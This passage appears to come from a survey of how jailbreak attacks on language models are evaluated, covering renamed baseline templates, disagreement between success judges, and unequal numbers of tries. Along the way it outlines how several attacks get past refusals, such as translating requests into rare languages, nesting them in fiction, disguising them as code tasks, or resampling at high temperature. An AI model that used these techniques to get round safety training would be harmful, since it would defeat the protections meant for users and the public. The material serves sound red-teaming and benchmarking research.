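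Providers also surround their models with different instructions and filters. In PAIR's tests, Llama 2 and the GPT models had system prompts, but Claude and Gemini did not. Chao and colleagues warn that the same prompts may produce different results in a web interface, which can have its own system prompt and settings. Deng and colleagues concluded that Bard and Bing Chat were filtering responses as well as relying on the model to refuse, so a template might get the model to comply and still be blocked by the filter. Some providers also withhold the token probabilities that AutoDAN needs. Models phrase refusals differently too, which can cause a keyword judge to misclassify responses.

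Finally, the new provider may already have defended its model against the template. Zhu and colleagues point out that providers can blacklist prompts posted online. The best evidence is that some GPTFuzzer seeds succeeded less often on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 than on the March version, a comparison that required no name changes. The backtranslation researchers also found AutoDAN less effective on the June version and used the March version instead. Training against these particular templates is the most likely explanation for the declines, but outsiders cannot confirm it because they cannot see the training data.

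In 2026, *CRaFT* still took AutoDAN's starting population from the original AutoDAN dataset for a test on a Gemma 3 model. Inserting a current model's name would leave the rest of that old wording unchanged.

### How much do the names matter?

Neither *MasterKey* nor *SHIELD* reports how the same prompts performed on the same model with and without the swap, so the size of the effect of swapping names is a guess. The indirect evidence is mixed.

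An attack can succeed even when the prompt names the wrong model. The AutoDAN slides show a prompt that addresses Llama 2 and succeeds on GPT-3.5. This example suggests that the other transferred prompts also kept Llama 2's name. If so, about two-thirds of them worked on a model with a different name.

The same slides contain a hint that names can matter. The hand-written prompt in the example also addresses Llama 2, and it failed on GPT-3.5. The AutoDAN paper's hand-written prompt succeeded only 0.4% of the time on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, although Yu and colleagues found that most public templates worked on a typical request to that version. If the 0.4% also came from a prompt that used Llama 2's name, the researchers had taken a prompt written for ChatGPT, replaced the name with another model's, and tested it on ChatGPT's model. The wrong name might explain part of the low score,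 but so might a weak choice of prompt or differences between the two studies' requests and judges.

The *MasterKey* results show how hard it is to isolate the effect of changing providers. The public prompts succeeded in 21.1% of queries to GPT-3.5, 7.1% to GPT-4, 0.6% to Bing Chat and 0.4% to Bard. Success fell by two-thirds from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, even though the provider and the names were the same. Stronger safety training and response filters, rather than the change of provider, could explain the further drop on Bing Chat and Bard.

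### A tuned attack against a renamed baseline

Deng and colleagues went on to compare these prompts with their own attack, MasterKey. It uses a language model that they trained to rewrite jailbreak prompts, with a reward for each chatbot on which a rewritten prompt worked. The training data also included a prompt that they had written to work on Bard and Bing Chat. As another baseline, they had GPT-4 rewrite the public prompts without this training. Averaged over the four categories of request, the success rates per query were:

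| Target | Public prompts | Rewritten by GPT-4 | MasterKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.1% | 32.7% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4 | 7.2% | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Bing Chat | 0.6% | 1.5% | 13.6% |
| Bard | 0.4% | 2.1% | 14.5% |

MasterKey roughly doubled the success rate of the public prompts on the two OpenAI models, for which people had written them. On Bing Chat and Bard, where only the names in the public prompts were changed, its success rate was more than 20 times theirs. That ratio exaggerates the gain because the public prompts' success rate was near zero, and in percentage points MasterKey gained more on GPT-3.5 than on Bard. Still, ordinary rewriting achieved about half of MasterKey's gain on GPT-3.5 and only about an eighth of it on Bard. Most of MasterKey's advantage on Bard therefore seems to come from fitting the attack to the target, which was not done for the public prompts.

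Tuning an attack to its target can matter this much even when no names change. The backtranslation paper tests a defence that guesses the user's request from the model's draft answer, then checks whether the model would refuse that request. Prompts that PAIR found by searching on an undefended Vicuna model succeeded 6% of the time against the defended one, compared with 44% when PAIR searched on the defended model directly. On GPT-3.5, the figures were 12% and 24%. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) also found that adapting an attack to each target greatly changed its success rate.

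Beating an old template that has only had its names swapped does not show that a new search method is better, because the old method's search was never run against the target model. The same is true of beating transferred AutoDAN prompts.

A researcher can fairly leave a baseline unadapted in a transfer test, which measures how well finished prompts work on models they were not made for. The new attack must then be left unadapted too. Both methods should search for prompts on the same source model, and the researcher should send both sets to the new target without using its responses to improve either. The comparison described earlier, in which every method produced its prompts on Qwen3-8B, follows this design. A name swap can be part of a transfer test if the researcher fixes the swapping rule in advance and applies it to both attacks.

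A comparison of the search methods themselves should run each search on the target model. PAIR and GPTFuzzer can do this even on a closed model, with GPTFuzzer starting from seeds whose names have been changed to match the target. AutoDAN usually cannot, so papers should label its score on a closed model as a transfer result.

### A check with four arms

A researcher can measure how much a baseline loses through poor adaptation by running it in four versions on the same target:

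- Original text: the prompts as they were, with the old names.
- Names swapped: the same prompts with the target's name and its developer's.
- Names removed: the same prompts with neutral words such as "you" and "the developer".
- Search re-run: new prompts from the baseline's own search on the target, starting from the renamed text.

The requests, system prompt, sampling settings and judge must be the same in every arm. The name changes should apply only to the text around the request. In the fourth arm, the researcher should finish the search, freeze the prompts and then collect one new response to each, as in the other arms. Otherwise, the fourth arm would get many chances to succeed and the others only one.

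Suppose the researcher tests 100 requests and gets these invented results:

| Version of the baseline | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 12 |
| Names swapped | 18 |
| Names removed | 20 |
| Search re-run | 46 |

Every arm uses the same requests, so the researcher can compare the results request by request. A suitable method is the exact McNemar test, which ignores requests where two arms have the same outcome. If the change between the arms has no effect, each remaining request is equally likely to favour either arm.

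Suppose that the original and the renamed text both succeed on eight requests, the original alone on four and the renamed text alone on ten. There are then 14 disagreements, and the test asks how often 14 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as ten to four:

p = 2 × P(X ≥ 10) = 2 × 1,471 / 16,384 ≈ 0.18

Here X is the number of heads in 14 fair tosses. A split this uneven would occur about 18% of the time by chance, so the six-point gain from swapping names is weak evidence of a real effect. The other comparisons work the same way:

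| Comparison | First succeeds alone | Second succeeds alone | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, names swapped | 4 | 10 | 0.18 |
| Names swapped, names removed | 5 | 7 | 0.77 |
| Names swapped, search re-run | 4 | 32 | 0.000002 |

In this example, repeating the search clearly helps, but the effect of the names remains uncertain. Suppose a new attack, tuned on the same target, succeeds on 50 of the 100 requests. It leads the renamed baseline by 32 points but the re-run baseline by only four, so most of the larger lead came from comparing a tuned attack with an untuned one. If 16 requests succeed only with the new attack and 12 only with the re-run baseline, p is about 0.57, and the researcher has no good evidence that the new method is better.

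A hundred requests are enough to detect a large effect from re-running the search, but too few to detect a small effect from the names. With 14 disagreements, p would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the split were at least 12 to two, a difference of ten points. The same six-point gain on HarmBench's 400 text requests, with the same proportion of disagreements, would give a p of about 0.002.

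If all 100 requests use one template, the test shows only how renaming affects that template. To learn about renaming in general, the researcher needs many templates and should look at how the effect varies among them. A trivial edit would also help as a control, such as the extra space or greeting that *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* adds to its prompts. If an extra space changes as many outcomes as a new name does, the name itself probably isn't the cause.

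## Who decides that an attack succeeded, and can the judge change the ranking?

Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two attacks even when the requests and target models stay the same. In such a comparison, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that PAIR led AutoDAN by 28 percentage points under one judge and trailed it by 16 under another. Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of success, and some from mistakes.

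### Kinds of judge

Keyword matching, which only checks for refusal phrases, is the simplest method. It is free and always gives the same result on the same text, but it does not check whether the response answers the request. It can also misclassify a real answer as a refusal. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmful answer that counts as a failure because it contains the word "illegally". Some researchers search for agreeing phrases such as "Sure" instead.

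Trained classifiers, such as GPTFuzzer's RoBERTa model and HarmBench's classifier built on Llama 2 13B, learn from labelled responses. Anyone can run them and get the same results, but they may do worse on responses unlike their training examples. General moderation software is a poor substitute because it looks for harmful language. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a response can be toxic without answering the request, or can answer it in neutral language.

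A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge if it receives the request, the response and a rubric (a set of written criteria). This works for new kinds of request without further training, but the verdicts depend on which model is used, and some models sometimes refuse to judge. GPT-4o declined 2.4% of the judging tasks that Huang and colleagues gave it, and GPT-4o-mini declined 5.5%.

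Researchers usually check the other judges against human labels. Human labelling is slow and expensive, and labellers also need a definition of success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), labellers counted malicious code as harmful even if it would not run, as long as the response was an attempt to comply. A researcher measuring practical help to an attacker would label the same response differently.

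Huang and colleagues surveyed 37 jailbreak papers. In their table, at least 16 papers use refusal keywords to judge whether an attack succeeded, at least 16 use a GPT model, and only about five use human labels. Some papers use several methods. Huang and colleagues suspect that researchers still use keyword matching because they need scores they can compare with those in older papers.

### Why avoiding a refusal is not the same as helping

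Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. Its creators had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 and printed the beginning of an apparently dangerous response. When Souly and colleagues read complete responses, they found that the model had not refused, but most of its responses were too empty or incoherent to be useful to an attacker.

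Their own judge, StrongREJECT, scores both willingness and quality. A language model first decides whether the response is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no). It then rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5, and the program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. The final score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

For example, a response that does not refuse and is rated 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing has rescaled ratings of 0.25 and 0.75, so it scores 0.5. A refusal always scores 0. A response that does not refuse but gets the lowest rating on both scales also scores 0, although keyword matching would count it as a full success.

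Souly and colleagues compared nine automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses from 17 jailbreaks. The table below shows six of the judges. The middle column gives the average difference from the human score on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 matched the human ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse.

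| Judge | Average difference from human score | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| PAIR's original rubric | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, trained classifier | −0.02 | 0.90 |

Keyword matching tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order, and would have been less reliable than picking a winner at random. The test may favour StrongREJECT a little, because the same people designed the judge and the labelling task. But HarmBench's classifier, which other researchers built, did almost as well.

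One reason for the inflated scores is that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers. This effect is smaller in stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 33.1% of benchmark performance for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting.

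### The same attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, three small downloadable models. They used the 50 AdvBench requests from the original PAIR experiments. The three judges were keyword matching, a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of responses, and the language model Qwen3-30B, which followed the StrongREJECT rubric and counted scores above 0.5 as successes.

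| Attack | Judge | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Keywords | 88% | 96% | 90% | 91.3% |
| PAIR | Classifier | 60% | 44% | 34% | 46.0% |
| PAIR | Rubric | 8% | 34% | 20% | 20.7% |
| AutoDAN | Keywords | 4% | 100% | 86% | 63.3% |
| AutoDAN | Classifier | 0% | 4% | 16% | 6.7% |
| AutoDAN | Rubric | 0% | 64% | 46% | 36.7% |
| Translation | Keywords | 92% | 100% | 96% | 96.0% |
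| Translation | Classifier | 50% | 80% | 58% | 62.7% |
| Translation | Rubric | 2% | 6% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Plain request | Keywords | 0% | 30% | 8% | 12.7% |
| Plain request | Classifier | 0% | 4% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Plain request | Rubric | 0% | 24% | 0% | 8.0% |

PAIR beats AutoDAN on average under the first two judges but loses to it under the rubric. A paper could therefore present either method as the stronger baseline by choosing a different judge for the same attack prompts. The reversal comes from Vicuna and Qwen3, since PAIR stays ahead on Llama 2 under all three judges.

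The translation attack translates each request into four less widely used languages, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translates the responses back into English. It ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under the rubric. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna responses that a separate scoring model had selected and found that 31 translated the request instead of answering it. Such a response contains no refusal, so keyword matching counts it as a success.

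The rubric is not always the strictest judge. DeepInception, an attack that sets the request inside layers of fiction, scored zero under the classifier on all three models but averaged 37.3% under the rubric.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once, on small models and few requests, and do not claim that their results are statistically significant. They also had no independent human labels to check Qwen3-30B's judgments against. Souly and colleagues tested the same rubric with a different model, so their accuracy figures do not apply to Qwen3-30B.

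The three judges did not always assess the same response. When an attack produced several candidates, the keyword judge counted the request as a success if at least one candidate contained no refusal phrase. The classifier assessed only the candidate that the scoring model picked, while the rubric judge scored every candidate and kept the highest score. These selection rules may explain some of the gap between judges. PAIR also had more responses to choose from than AutoDAN, and two follow-up experiments showed that such differences can affect the results.

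Qwen3-30B judged PAIR's attempts during the search and also judged the results. This overlap should, if anything, help PAIR, so it does not explain why PAIR fell behind AutoDAN under the rubric. It is a bigger concern in comparisons that PAIR wins.

### How often judges agree with people

Chao and colleagues tested six judges before choosing one for the 2024 version of PAIR. They collected 100 responses to AdvBench requests, about half of them real jailbreaks, and had three experts label each one. The experts' majority vote served as the reference.

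| Judge | Agreement with experts | Failures wrongly accepted | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Keyword matching | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |

They chose Llama Guard because they considered false positives the worse error and wanted others to be able to reproduce their results, but it missed nearly half of the real jailbreaks. They describe its false positive rate as the lowest, although BERT's was lower and GPT-4 Turbo's was the same. The gap between BERT's 4% and Llama Guard's 7% amounts to one or two responses, because the sample had only about 50 failed attacks. The difference between the two GPT-4 models is much larger, so "GPT-4 as judge" is an incomplete description of a method.

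Mu's September 2026 study tested six judges on two larger sets of human-labeled responses. Five of the judges need a general-purpose language model, and Mu gave all five the same one so that only their procedures differed. The first set has 400 responses from four models. The second has 330 from GPT-4o mini, none of them outright refusals, which makes them harder to classify. Both sets include responses to PAIR.

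JADES was the best judge on both sets. It breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement, and HarmBench came third. The judges from JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar did noticeably worse.

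A high agreement rate can hide many errors. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, but only 73 of the 330 responses were successes, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 78%. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench's judge accepted about 85 responses, about 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 real successes. The attack success rate it measured, about 26%, was close to the true 22% only because many of the errors cancelled out.

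Each of Mu's two datasets comes from a team that also built one of the judges, so the labels may reflect that team's idea of success. The team behind the first dataset built JADES, so JADES's win on the second is better evidence for it than its result on the first.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results, based on 6,642 human labels of responses from four downloadable models under attacks that included PAIR and GCG. Four widely used judges, among them HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, averaged slightly more than 50% accuracy. But the study labelled only responses that another automated judge had already accepted, and balanced harmful and harmless examples for the main accuracy test. This removed the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The result is therefore compatible with Mu's, because judges do well on a typical mixture of responses and badly on the doubtful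 ones, which often account for the difference between two attacks' scores.

### GuidedBench

Huang and colleagues argue that judges make mistakes because nobody tells them what a successful answer to a particular request must contain. Their benchmark, GuidedBench, has 200 requests, each with a checklist of about four points covering what an attacker would need to know and the steps they would need to take. A language model checks which points appear in the response, and the score is the share it finds.

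They tested ten attacks on five models and scored the responses with GuidedBench and three existing judges. The results for the three baseline methods were:

| | GuidedBench | StrongREJECT | PAIR's rubric | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 30.1% | 73.1% | 30.3% | 68.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 20.0% | 35.9% | 26.1% | 47.7% |
| PAIR | 14.6% | 57.2% | 15.3% | 29.9% |

PAIR scores 21 points higher than GPTFuzzer under StrongREJECT but lower under the other three judges. AutoDAN leads in every column, but its average covers only two Llama models because it could not search on the GPT and Claude models. The GuidedBench figures are the average share of each checklist that was completed, so 30% could mean complete answers to 30% of requests or partial answers to most of them.

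The checklist seems to prevent many false positives. Huang and colleagues used a language model to find responses that had clearly failed in one of five ways, then measured how often each judge counted them as successful attacks. Keyword matching accepted 88% of responses that merely reworded the request, HarmBench 64%, StrongREJECT 17% and GuidedBench 5%. For garbled text, the rates were 74%, 36%, 11% and 4%. A few of these responses contained something harmful, so not every acceptance was an error.

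Scores also varied less between judge models with the checklists, with a variance of 0.008 compared with at least 0.043 for the overall scores of the other three judges. In a check of 700 responses, the main judge model agreed with two human experts 97% and 95% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 93% of the time. The main drawback is that someone has to write and review a checklist for every new request.

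### How judge errors change the success rate

The effect of a judge's mistakes can be calculated. Let α be the share of requests on which an attack truly succeeds, with one response per request. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The reported ASR includes both kinds of accepted response:

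expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose two attacks each truly succeed on 30 of 100 requests, and the judge recognises 90% of those successes, or 27 for each attack. The first attack's failures are plain refusals, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of them, or 3.5 out of 70 on average. The second attack's failures are rambling answers that avoid the question, and the judge wrongly accepts 25% of them, or 17.5 out of 70 on average.

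| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 30% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 30.5% |
| Second attack | 30% | 0.90 | 0.25 | 44.5% |

The second attack appears to lead by 14 points, although the two are equally good. Even if it truly succeeded on only 20% of requests, its expected ASR would be 38%, still well ahead of the first. Because the error is systematic, testing more requests would only make the false lead look more statistically convincing.

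A researcher who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the second attack, this gives (0.445 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.30, the true rate. The correction becomes unreliable when the TPR and FPR are close, because small errors in either then change the result a lot.

A judge can have similar overall accuracy on two target models and still distort their success rates differently. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this formula to an example in which an attack truly succeeds half the time on each model, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected ASR is 46% on one model and 60% on the other, because the judge misses more successes on the first and accepts more failures on the second.

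### Why error rates differ by attack and provider

Different attacks fail in different ways. The translation attack produces translations of the request, while a gibberish suffix can produce confused text that a judge mistakes for an answer. Judges can also underrate a successful attack. Huang and colleagues found that responses to PAIR often include safety warnings or an educational framing, which can lead a judge to reject an answer that contains harmful information. Such underrating does not seem to be the main source of error in their results, since PAIR's average was lower under GuidedBench than under any other judge.

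A judge's error rate also depends on the target model, because each company trains its models to refuse in its own style. PAIR found no successes on 100 requests to Claude 2.1, so Llama Guard must have rejected all of the roughly 9,000 responses. At the 7% false positive rate measured in the earlier test of six judges, it would have wrongly accepted about 600 of them. Claude's refusals were evidently much easier to recognise than the failed responses in that test.

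Other judges made the opposite mistake with the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding from the Simple Adaptive Attacks paper that both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful compliance. This rarely happened with other models. A researcher who moves a baseline from ChatGPT to Claude may therefore see its score change because of the judge, even if the prompts work equally well on both.

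Measurements on newer models show similar variation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of the labelled responses to plain requests from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and 58% of those from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Some language models also favour their own writing, which is a reason not to use the target model as the judge.

### Attacks that search against their own judge

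An attack that uses a judge during its search can benefit from that judge's mistakes. PAIR stops at the first response its judge accepts, and GPTFuzzer keeps a template when its judge accepts a response to it. If the same judge also decides the final result, every false positive that ended a search is reported as a success. The original experiments with PAIR, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer all used the same judge for both steps.

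More tries make the problem worse because false positives accumulate. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses would produce a false success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 independent tries. With PAIR's full budget of 90 tries, the figure would be about 60%. In practice, errors tend to cluster on certain requests, so the actual figure would probably be lower, but a judge that rarely errs on single responses can still be unsuitable for a long search.

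*A Coin Flip for Safety* found this pattern with Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks tested. Multiplying each attack's ASR by the share of accepted responses that people also considered harmful gave Best-of-N the lowest score. The paper classes PAIR among the attacks that do not use a judge's feedback, but this does not fit PAIR's standard loop, in which the judge decides when to stop.

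A search can also follow a judge's score directly. GCG-REINFORCE, a variant of GCG, rewards suffixes whose responses the judge rates as harmful. This could lead it to suffixes whose responses score highly without being harmful. The evidence that this happens is weaker than for Best-of-N. As the attacks in the study progressed, human ratings of harm did not clearly rise, but the judges' scores did not consistently rise either.

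### An independent judge and human labels

The first remedy is to save the responses from both attacks and score them all with a judge that neither search used. This judge should run on a different model from the judges used in the searches, since two rubrics on the same model may share its mistakes.

A poor judge inside the search can still make PAIR look weaker than it is. If that judge accepts a useless response, PAIR stops without using the rest of its budget, and the final judge then rejects the response. Two attacks that both need a search judge should use the same one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several accepted responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

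Adding more automated judges and taking a vote does not reliably solve the problem. The same study found requests on which the judges almost all agreed but were usually wrong.

The second remedy is to have people label a sample of responses for every combination of attack and target. The labelers should follow a written definition of success and not know which attack produced each response. The sample must include responses the judge rejected as well as those it accepted, because labels on accepted responses alone reveal false positives but not the missed successes needed to estimate the TPR. For attacks that make many tries, the sample should come from the responses that determined the final result, because selection makes the judge's errors more common among them.

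These samples need to be fairly large. If people label 100 failed responses from one attack and find that the judge wrongly accepted five, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 2% to 11%. For an attack with a true success rate of 30%, that uncertainty alone could move the expected ASR by about six points. Human labels also have some error. The experts in PAIR's test of six judges agreed with one another 95% of the time.

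## Did both attacks get the same number of tries and the same care?

In many published comparisons, the new attack got more tries than the baseline, or its creators set it up more carefully. Either advantage can give the new attack a large lead even if its method is no better. In one well-documented case, researchers judged their own attack by the best of 392 responses and a competing attack by a single response.

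### What two success rates must have in common

Suppose that in one experiment a new attack succeeds 65% of the time and an older one 40%. The claim that the new attack is better goes beyond that experiment. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together justify such a comparison. The two rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

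They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If doctors compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, nobody would accept the result, however many patients took part. Comparing a best-of-K rate with a one-shot rate is the same mistake, and testing more requests does not correct it. Judge errors and test questions that are not harmful violate the second condition.

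Readers often cannot tell whether a comparison meets the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define the attack success rate ambiguously and release code that leaves out the calculation. Correcting the comparison afterwards is often impossible unless the researchers saved detailed records of each attempt.

### The best of 392 against a single response

Their main example is a 2023 test on Llama 2 13B. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks each token, such as the temperature. They tried 49 combinations of settings and drew eight responses with each, for a total of 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a separate classifier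 judged it.

In the comparison, GCG ran for 500 steps on each request, and one response to the final suffix was judged. Generation Exploitation scored 89% and GCG scored 31%.

The 89% is roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% is the share for which one particular response succeeds. If every response to every request had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 0.6% would produce the 89%. The result therefore does not show that Generation Exploitation is the more effective attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would take responses to 392 of the 500 suffixes GCG produced along the way and count a request as a success if any response succeeded.

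They also tested whether the settings themselves made the model less safe, by drawing 49 responses with each combination. On the 13B model, the one-shot success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

Suppose that at a low temperature, two requests out of ten always succeed and the other eight always fail. The one-shot rate and the best-of-49 rate are then both 20%. If a higher temperature gives all ten requests a 20% chance on each try, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. Much of Generation Exploitation's advantage seems to have come from combining varied responses with many tries.

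### What extra tries are worth

The formula from the first section, 1 − (1 − p)^K, gives the chance that at least one of K independent tries succeeds, where p is the chance that a single try succeeds. All K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

For an attack that succeeds on 1% of tries, this gives:

| Tries per request | Chance of at least one success |
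|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 9 | 9% |
| 90 | 60% |
| 392 | 98% |

PAIR's default budget is 90 tries, but Nguyen and colleagues gave it only 9 in their 2026 comparison. If the formula applied to PAIR, a 60% success rate with 90 tries would fall to 9% with 9 tries, even if the prompts were just as good.

The formula is only a rough guide to real attacks, partly because some requests are harder than others. If half the requests succeed on 2% of tries and the other half never do, the average is still 1%, but 90 tries per request produce a success on only 42% of requests. Different versions of one prompt also vary in how well they work. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) proves that several responses to one version are never more likely to produce a success than the same number of responses to separate, randomly chosen versions. The gap grows as the versions' success rates vary more.

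The assumption that tries are independent also fails for PAIR and other adaptive attacks. PAIR's second prompt depends on the target's response to the first, so the chance of success changes from one try to the next. It may rise if the attacker model uses earlier responses to improve its prompts, or fall if it repeats itself or drifts off topic.

Extra tries also don't help if they are all the same. According to *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), tries can differ only through random changes to the prompt or randomness in the target or its defences. At temperature 0, sending one prompt 90 times produces practically the same response each time.

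A researcher who has saved many independent responses can calculate the success rate for a smaller budget exactly. If k of M saved responses to a request were successful, the chance that a random selection of K of them contains a success is:

1 − C(M − k, K) / C(M, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if 5 of 100 responses succeeded, ten tries have a 42% chance of including at least one success. Averaging this chance over all requests gives the best-of-ten success rate. The method suits repeated plain requests but not PAIR, whose later prompts depend on its earlier ones.

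### Repeating the plain request

In the test on Llama 2 7B described in the first section, 50 tries of each plain request scored 83%, compared with 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from the original study but expected the two to agree on most responses. The judges may agree less than they expected, because text generated at their temperature of 2.0 is often incoherent, and judges differ widely in how they score incoherent answers.

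Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. They sent each of 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times. At least one response counted as a success for 100% of requests under keyword matching, 80% under the trained classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT rubric. One of the researchers also read the responses and put the share at about 42%, but this was an informal check without written criteria. With only one response per request, the unchanged requests had scored zero under all three judges.

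The 50% is higher than the rubric score of any of the eight attacks in the main experiment on Llama 2. The best of them, DeepInception, scored 30% with one response per request, and PAIR scored 8% with up to nine. The number of tries differed greatly, so this does not show that the attacks are useless, but it is unclear whether PAIR did better than nine plain requests would have done.

If every request had the same chance of success, a 50% success rate after 100 tries would imply a chance of about 0.7% per try, and nine tries would succeed on about 6% of requests. If some requests are easier than others, the figure for nine tries would be higher. PAIR's 8% is only four requests out of 50, so there is no good evidence that its rewriting helped on this model. A direct test would take nine responses to each plain request and judge them in the same way.

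Repeating the plain request works as a baseline only if the target's responses vary. In PAIR's own experiments, the targets ran at temperature 0, so repetition would have achieved almost nothing. PAIR's success in those tests must therefore have come from its different prompts, though not necessarily from its use of feedback. Best-of-N is a more useful baseline at temperature 0 because it makes small random changes to the request on every try. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend it in general as a stronger alternative to plain repetition.

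### Different budgets, different winners

In their other follow-up experiment, Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing how many tries each one got. The attacks were DeepInception and one they call rewriting, in which the target model itself rewords the request over several rounds. They scored both sets of results with the StrongREJECT rubric.

| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
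|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) |
| Revised set-up | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

Rewriting led by 32 points in the original set-up and trailed by 50 in the revised one. Nguyen and colleagues note that they changed both the number of responses and the number of separate searches for rewriting, so the reversal is not due to the response limit alone.

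The number of searches may explain most of rewriting's original lead. If one search succeeds 16% of the time, at least one of five independent searches would succeed about 58% of the time, which is close to the observed 64%. By the same calculation, five tries at 32% each should give DeepInception 85%, but it reached only 66%, probably because some requests were much harder for it than others. With only 50 requests, both calculations are rough.

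A larger test shows that the ranking of attacks can depend on the size of the budget they share. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 11 attacks with a limit of 100 target responses per request. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, the branching extension of PAIR, led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five responses, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100.

The table shows some of their average results across five targets (two Llama 3.1 models, two open-weight gpt-oss models from OpenAI, and GPT-4o). They used 200 requests from HarmBench, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 was the judge. Each failed request counts as 100 responses in the last column.

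| Attack | Success within 100 responses | Average responses used |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 27.7% | 80.4 |
| GPTFuzzer | 43.7% | 62.4 |
| PAIR | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| TAP | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| Best-of-N | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| CodeAttack | 90.7% | n/a |
| ReNeLLM | 98.7% | 3.9 |

CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task and has only eight fixed templates, so it used at most eight responses per request. ReNeLLM has an attacker model reword the request, then places it inside a structured scenario. All three usual baselines did worse than CodeAttack's eight templates and Best-of-N's random changes. He et al. conclude that more complex methods are not reliably more effective.

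An equal limit still suits some methods better than others. One hundred responses per request is slightly more than PAIR's default budget but a fifth of GPTFuzzer's original budget of 500. AutoDAN normally relies on token probabilities, which the rules of this test do not assume the attacker can see, so its score may be a poor measure of the original method. The final scores could also include many false positives, since a judge that errs occasionally has up to 100 chances to do so on each request.

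PAIR scored 78.5% on GPT-4o in this test, but *For Research Purpose Only* reported a score of 2%. The two tests may differ in more than their budgets. Still, a new attack that scored 50% on GPT-4o would look much better than PAIR if compared with the 2% result, but worse if compared with the 78.5% result.

### How a baseline becomes too weak

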